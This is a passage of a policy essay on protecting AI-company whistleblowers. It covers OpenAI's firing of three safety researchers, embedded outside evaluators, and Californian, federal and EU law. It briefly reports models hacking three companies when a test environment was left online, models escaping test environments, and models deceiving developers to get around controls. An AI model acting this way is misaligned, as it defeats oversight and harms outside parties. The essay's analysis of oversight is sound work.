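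2. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused".
3. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in some of their chats with Greenblatt on the messaging app Signal.
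4. About a week later, on 1 October, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the fired employees violated "clear policies for handling sensitive information", and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns or speaking out. It later told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It also said that staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

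The researchers say they never shared confidential information outside the company and that OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. The newsletter Understanding AI compared the reasons the researchers say they heard in their final meetings. Korbak says he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked secrets.

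Wang says the only reason she was given was that she had opened an executive's email. She had access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the company to remove that access when she no longer needed it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the information, but it has not publicly said so.

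### What outsiders cannot judge

OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three fired researchers allegedly mishandled, who received it or which rules they broke. The company referred to a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. It may have legal reasons for saying little about former employees, and describing a leak in detail could reveal the secret again. But a company with no good case would also have reason to say little. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was grounds for dismissal.

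Some evidence counts against the simplest version of each side's story. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that 394 of the company's employees signed a petition to slow the development of advanced AI. If that many colleagues signed, safety advocacy alone doesn't explain why OpenAI chose these three, though they were unusually prominent advocates. It is also odd that OpenAI reportedly gave them such different reasons if they were simply caught leaking.

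SB 53 might not protect everything they did, even if their account is entirely true. It covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. Balesni's conversation with a senior executive could qualify if he had reasonable cause to believe the new designs posed a catastrophic risk. A conversation with Greenblatt or METR probably would not, because the law doesn't list outside researchers. The timing of the dismissals is also ambiguous, because they came soon after both months of internal campaigning and a leak.

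The effect on colleagues' willingness to speak up does not depend on who is right. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that people still at OpenAI had become afraid to raise safety concerns or speak with outside groups. Before his dismissal, he had posted that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say it, according to thezvi, a blogger who covers AI. The three say that such openness was normal until they lost their jobs. Their evidence for a chilling effect is what former colleagues have told them, and nobody has published a survey that could confirm it.

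Their letter asked OpenAI to set clear rules for how staff may work with outside safety groups, to keep models' reasoning readable and to honour its promise to bring in outside evaluators. In a memo to staff, an OpenAI research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. Agreeing is easy, as thezvi points out, and clear written rules would be better evidence that the company means it.

### Resigning to speak

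Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned publicly that AI could wipe out humanity. On 5 October he told the New York City Council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on its current path, and that the companies were being "extremely reckless". Logan Graham, representing Anthropic, told the same hearing that the company welcomed "smart regulation" and that getting AI wrong would have real consequences.

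Coxon's warning had an effect few internal reports could match. After he resigned, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the idea of slowing down, although the Hugging Face breach and the staff petition were also putting pressure on them to do so. He could share his warning without revealing company secrets because it was mostly a judgement about where the industry was heading. An employee who knows about a specific flaw in an unreleased model has a harder choice, because the details that would make her warning useful are often confidential. If she resigns, she also can't see whether anyone fixes the flaw.

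### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators could find such flaws themselves, and employees could tell them things that would never reach a regulator. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators the same access as employees.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR in October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. METR's staff get office space, company hardware and internal tools, and Anthropic has told its employees to share information with them. According to the announcement, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Employees may not share some categories of information, including model architectures, because Anthropic considers the risk of leaks too high. That could be a serious gap, since the OpenAI researchers were worried about a change in architecture that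 makes a model's reasoning harder to read.

OpenAI first ran a pilot with METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has published the most detail about its terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.

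Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but cannot request a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it in conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

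Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team skipped a safety test to meet a deadline. If Apollo can see the test logs, it can check them and publish the finding. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story, which might reveal who talked. The engineer may also be unable to speak to Apollo privately, because if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts the assessors, they must involve the company before having a substantive conversation, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

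Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time. Wang worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", whatever the formal terms allow.

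By early December, OpenAI and Apollo were arguing over how much Apollo could examine. Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had restricted the assessment to one part of a single model's training, according to Elbadil's *هل أصبحت وعود الشفافية في أوبن إيه آي مجرد حبر على ورق* (2026). An OpenAI employee countered that this part was the full training run of a frontier model. Nightingale warned that Apollo might not see enough to reach a conclusion. The agreement at least lets the assessors discuss such restrictions publicly. NRC inspectors and bank examiners seldom need to do so because they can demand the records.

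## Which lessons carry over to AI developers

The law lets NRC inspectors demand a plant's records, and they can usually understand the records because they know how reactors work. Whistleblowing in older industries depended on conditions like these. The table compares those industries with AI developers on six such conditions.

| Condition | Older industries | AI developers | Does the lesson carry over? |
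|---|---|---|---|
| A clear standard of what is unsafe | Regulators set detailed rules | Each company largely sets its own | In part |
| Harm that people can count | Deaths, injuries, false bills | Some incidents, but no catastrophes so far | Fails for catastrophes |
| An authority able to judge a technical report | Specialist regulators | State officials with little AI expertise | Fails for now |
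| Penalties that matter to the company | Plant closures, production caps, import bans | Fines of up to $1 million | Yes, but current law mostly ignores it |
| What the employee stands to lose | Mainly pay and career | Pay, career, shares and sometimes a visa | Yes |
| Legitimate secrecy | Mainly commercial | Commercial, but also a matter of public safety | In part |

### Clear rules and countable harm

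George Galatis could point out that workers at Millstone moved more hot fuel at once than the plant's safety case allowed. An AI researcher rarely has such a precise standard to cite. California's SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover, among other things, how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and how it reviews the risks before using a model extensively inside the company. But the company chooses its own tests and thresholds, so an employee can far more easily report that the company violated its framework than that the framework is inadequate.

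This gives companies a reason to promise little. Bullock and Arnold (2025) raised a similar problem in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to experts advising California on AI. The experts' draft seemed to protect reports of lawful but dangerous conduct only if the company had violated its own policies, and Bullock and Arnold warned that this would discourage strong policies. SB 53 is less restrictive, since covered employees can also report catastrophic risks. For other employees, the report must concern a violation of the law, and whether there is one may depend on what their company promised.

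Johnson and colleagues could count serious accidents before and after courts restricted retaliatory firing, but nobody can count AI catastrophes that have never happened. The nuclear industry has a similar problem with severe accidents, so it tracks smaller failures. AI developers could count skipped tests or cases where a model gets out of a test environment. But those counts would depend on companies noticing and recording the failures, which are easier to miss than a death at work.

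### Who judges the report and what it costs the company

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists four qualities that a government body needs if it is to receive safety information from AI developers. It must keep secrets, understand the technology, have the resources and legal authority to respond, and be independent. California's attorney general is independent of the developers and can sue them, but LawAI writes that the office needs access to specialised expertise. METR and Apollo have that expertise but cannot compel companies to act.

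Governments could fix this by hiring specialists and giving them powers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator to vet AI models that month. Specialists can still misjudge evidence, as nuclear specialists did when they failed to see what the boric acid at Davis-Besse meant, but a general law office would probably do worse.

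The lesson about penalties applies equally to AI developers. In California, the penalty for violating a safety framework is at most $1 million per violation. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) notes that annual revenue in the AI industry is often above $5 billion. A company with $5 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 105 minutes.

### Shares, visas and secrets

An AI employee may have much more to lose than a nurse or a factory worker. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data that put the median pay of engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it from shares or similar awards. The federal bill offers double back pay but doesn't specify whether that includes shares. If an engineer on the median pay gets half of it from shares and a court doubles only her salary, she would receive the same amount for a lost year as she would have earned by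 keeping her job.

Employers can also use shares to punish a whistleblower in subtler ways. Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees of private AI companies often cannot sell their shares until the company arranges a sale. They want the law to state that taking back shares counts as retaliation. Foreign employees have an additional fear, because if they lose their job they can also lose their visa and find it hard to pursue a claim.

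A confidentiality agreement can silence employees even if no court would enforce it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 GAO report which found that employees often don't know such agreements are unenforceable. The SEC punishes companies merely for imposing them, and one case in its 2024 fiscal year led to an $18 million penalty. SB 53 forbids AI developers to make such contracts with covered employees, but the federal bill would only stop companies from using them against someone who had already reported.

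However, some AI secrets deserve protection. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* argues that SB 53 doesn't go far enough, but accepts that companies have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure would let a company obtain a rival's secrets by hiring one of its employees. Such a law might also help criminals or foreign governments copy a dangerous capability.

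Since 2016, federal trade secrets law has protected people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't protect them if they report a danger that breaks no law. Other industries' experience with confidential reports to regulators is therefore a good guide for AI developers, but leaks to the press are a riskier model.

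### An engineer finds that a test is missing

Suppose a large developer in San Francisco has published a framework promising that, before its staff use a new model extensively, it will test whether the model can evade monitoring. An engineer who maintains the testing software finds no results for the newest model, although several hundred colleagues have been using it to write code for two weeks, so far without incident. Her manager says the team ran out of time.

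The table shows her position under Californian law, under the federal bill if it passes, and under EU law if she worked in the company's Paris office.

| | California | Federal bill | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she could report | A breach of the company's published framework | A failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" | A breach of the AI Act |
| To whom | The attorney general, other government agencies, her manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | Federal regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress, her manager, or a colleague with authority to act | Her employer or the authorities, including through the EU's online tool |
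| Protection | Damages, legal fees and a court order that can block retaliation while the case continues | Her job back, double back pay and damages | A ban on retaliation that also covers some relatives |
| Main weakness | Depends on what the framework promised | She may have no evidence of a specific danger | The AI Act may not cover a model used only inside the company |

In California, her best argument is that the company broke its published promise. Any employee can report a violation of the law, so she wouldn't have to show that she is a covered employee or that the model might kill more than 50 people. Large developers must also regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. If that summary falsely said that the test had taken place, she could report that too. If the company then fired her, she would only have to show that her report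 was a contributing factor, as under the aviation and finance laws.

However, her case could fail because SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. If the framework promised a test only "before deployment", the company could argue that using the model internally did not break that promise. She would then have to qualify as a covered employee and have reasonable cause to believe that the model posed a catastrophic risk. Nobody ran the test that would have provided evidence about that risk.

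The company might also say that it had changed its framework, since the law gives it 30 days to publish a change. Few people would know about the missing test, so managers could easily guess who had reported it, and LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly forbid them from trying to find out. Even if the attorney general believed her, the state could seek a fine under SB 53 but could not order the company to stop using the model.

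Unlike SB 53, the federal bill would protect her even if she were a contractor. But the only legal violations it covers are violations of federal law, so the company's broken promise under California law would not be enough. She would have to rely on the danger itself, and she would again lack evidence. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) points out another problem with the bill, which protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger. The company could run a hurried test the day after she complained and argue that it had responded appropriately. The paper recommends that Congress delete the quoted phrase. She would need only a reasonable belief that the company had failed to respond appropriately, but nobody knows how courts would interpret those words.

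A whistleblower would first have to complain to the Labor Department, and could go to court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Gitau and colleagues want the law to presume that any punishment within 90 days of a report is retaliation, unless the employer proves otherwise. An employer could avoid that presumption by waiting until the 90 days were over to retaliate.

If her employer were listed on a stock exchange and had told investors that it tested every model, she might also have a claim under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Act may protect employees whose disclosures involve securities or shareholder fraud.

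In Paris, she could expect an acknowledgement within seven days and substantive feedback within three months, the deadlines that Ganz and Koch cite from the EU directive. The model could do a lot of work in those three months. She would also have to link the missing test to a breach of EU law. Her position would be stronger if customers were already using the model, because the AI Act mainly regulates models that companies put on the European market.

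None of these laws clearly protects her if she tells METR, Apollo or a newspaper. If her job is to test models, her employer might also argue that she raised the problem only as part of that job. Ganz and Koch warn that American states don't consistently protect what lawyers call "duty speech", and recommend that AI laws cover it explicitly.

### Making the missing test expensive

Suppose the test would have taken a week and each week of delay costs the company $10 million. If there is a 10% chance that somebody reports the skipped test, a $1 million fine has an expected cost of $100,000, so skipping the test still saves the company $9.9 million on average.

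Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of worldwide revenue for retaliation. If skipping a test carried the same penalty, a company with $5 billion in revenue would face a fine of $50 million. With a 10% chance of a report, the fine would average $5 million, and the company would still save money by skipping the test. If better protection raised that chance to 25%, the average would rise to $12.5 million, and running the test would be cheaper. An order to stop using the model could also deter the company from skipping the test, but with a 10% chance of a report, the company would have to expect the stoppage to last more than ten weeks.

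Both penalties resemble ones that worked elsewhere. State whistleblower laws seemed to reduce accidents more reliably when they included punitive damages, and Millstone's owner changed its behavior only after its reactors stood idle. Developers can object that a stoppage would send their customers to a rival that took the same risk without being caught. Regular inspections of every large developer would make that less likely, but would not help against rivals in countries without such rules. This is a real disadvantage, though a week's testing would set a developer back much less than a ten-week stoppage.

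Kolt and colleagues warn that a duty to disclose test results may discourage companies from testing rigorously. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by punishing companies for skipping tests, making false statements or retaliating against whistleblowers, but not for reporting an alarming result from a good test.

### Contractors and dangers that break no law

Whistleblower cases can fail because the law covers too few workers, as happened under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. According to Gitau and colleagues, more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the Act were dismissed, many because the whistleblower worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress extended the Act to subsidiaries in 2010, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers contractors' employees.

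The federal AI bill could repeat this mistake. It covers contractors but defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so it leaves out people who test a developer's model for another organisation or without pay. The developer could punish them for speaking up by closing their accounts. Gitau and colleagues want the law to protect anyone who receives access to an unreleased model under a written agreement. Developers need to be able to exclude testers who break the rules, and they still could if they proved that they would have closed the account even if the tester had not spoken up.

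The case for protecting employees who report dangers that break no law is just as strong. LawAI imagines a company whose tests show that its model gives extremely effective guidance on making conventional explosives. SB 53's list of weapons includes only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones, so it would not protect an employee who reported those results unless the company had also broken a law.

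A broader rule might attract weak reports, as protection did in the Hamburg experiment. But higher unemployment benefits led to more safety complaints and more confirmed violations, so an AI regulator would probably receive good reports as well as bad ones. Narrow rules don't keep out bad reports either, as the SEC found when two people sent it thousands of tips in a year. It would be better to employ enough specialists to sort the reports quickly, so that an honest engineer doesn't have to prove a catastrophe to be protected.

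### Somebody other than the company's lawyers

SB 53 requires large developers to run a "reasonable" internal channel but doesn't specify who should control it. LawAI worries that a company could give the job to its own legal team, whose duty is to the company. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board oversee the channel, independently of senior managers and lawyers.

A company's lawyers should not decide whether an investigation goes ahead, but they can advise on it because they know the rules and are used to handling confidential information. Board control is not enough either. Ranbaxy's directors received detailed evidence of fabricated data and failed to fix the problem.

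An employee therefore also needs somebody to turn to outside the company. Bullock and Arnold recommended a secure government hotline or office for AI reports, with procedures for acting on them. The strongest objection is that a database of AI companies' weaknesses would be a valuable target for foreign governments. But many reports could leave out such sensitive information. The engineer in San Francisco could make her case with the published framework and an empty test record, without revealing how the model works. For more sensitive reports, Kolt and colleagues suggest using specialist cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies and limiting which officials see the details.

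Campaigners disagree about whether the law should also protect people who go public. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting them when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when a serious danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch, who helped write that proposal, advise against such protection in their own guide because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Given the security risks, a secure office is the better place to start, but only if it has the power to act, because employees whose reports lead to nothing have more reason to call a journalist.

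### Learning from near misses

On 30 July 2026, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. According to Lau and colleagues, a "misunderstanding" with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic had both failed to contain a model during testing. If either had an earlier near miss, a shared warning might have helped the other, as United's warning about the approach to Dulles might have helped the TWA crew.

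SB 53 would not reliably produce such warnings. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only after someone is hurt or property is damaged. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A bill Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would create a voluntary reporting system for AI safety incidents. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to require more reporting.

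Kolt and colleagues proposed a system in which developers share incidents and near misses with governments, independent experts and each other. It answers some of the companies' likely objections:

- Details of a model's design go only to the government, so competitors cannot copy them.
- Competitors can receive anonymous versions of damaging reports.
- Only developers that contribute information receive it, so nobody can benefit without taking part.
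- Companies could pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they participate in good faith.
- A law could limit their legal liability for what they report.

Anonymity would be weaker than in aviation. Thousands of pilots might have made the same mistake, but only a few companies build the most advanced models, and Kolt and colleagues concede that readers may guess which one filed a report. The limit on liability also needs an exception for deliberate choices. Otherwise, the manager in San Francisco could skip every test that threatened a deadline and file a report each time. The system should protect an engineer who accidentally connects a test to the internet, even from her own employer, because she may be the only person who knows what happened.

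### What the published figures should show

From January 2027, California's attorney general must send the state legislature and governor an annual summary of the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed. The summary leaves out reports that employees make only inside their companies, and the law doesn't require it to cover what happened to the whistleblowers. Ganz and Koch recommend that authorities also publish the outcomes of cases, how long they took and, ideally, how much compensation whistleblowers received. Companies could publish similar figures for their internal channels.

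AI developers may fear that journalists will treat a large number of reports as a scandal. That would give managers a reason to discourage reporting, just as some employers discourage workers from reporting injuries. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing the outcomes of reports. A company that received 40 reports and fixed 18 confirmed problems would look better than one that received four and fixed none.

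Small numbers can also reveal who made a report, and they are easy to misread. Suppose 15% of a company's staff leave in a normal year, and two of the five people who reported concerns leave. In a group of five, at least two people would leave by chance about one time in six, so the figure shows very little. If several companies pooled their figures and found that 30 of 75 whistleblowers left within a year, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Someone would still have to ask them why they left, since people who report problems may already have been unhappy at work.
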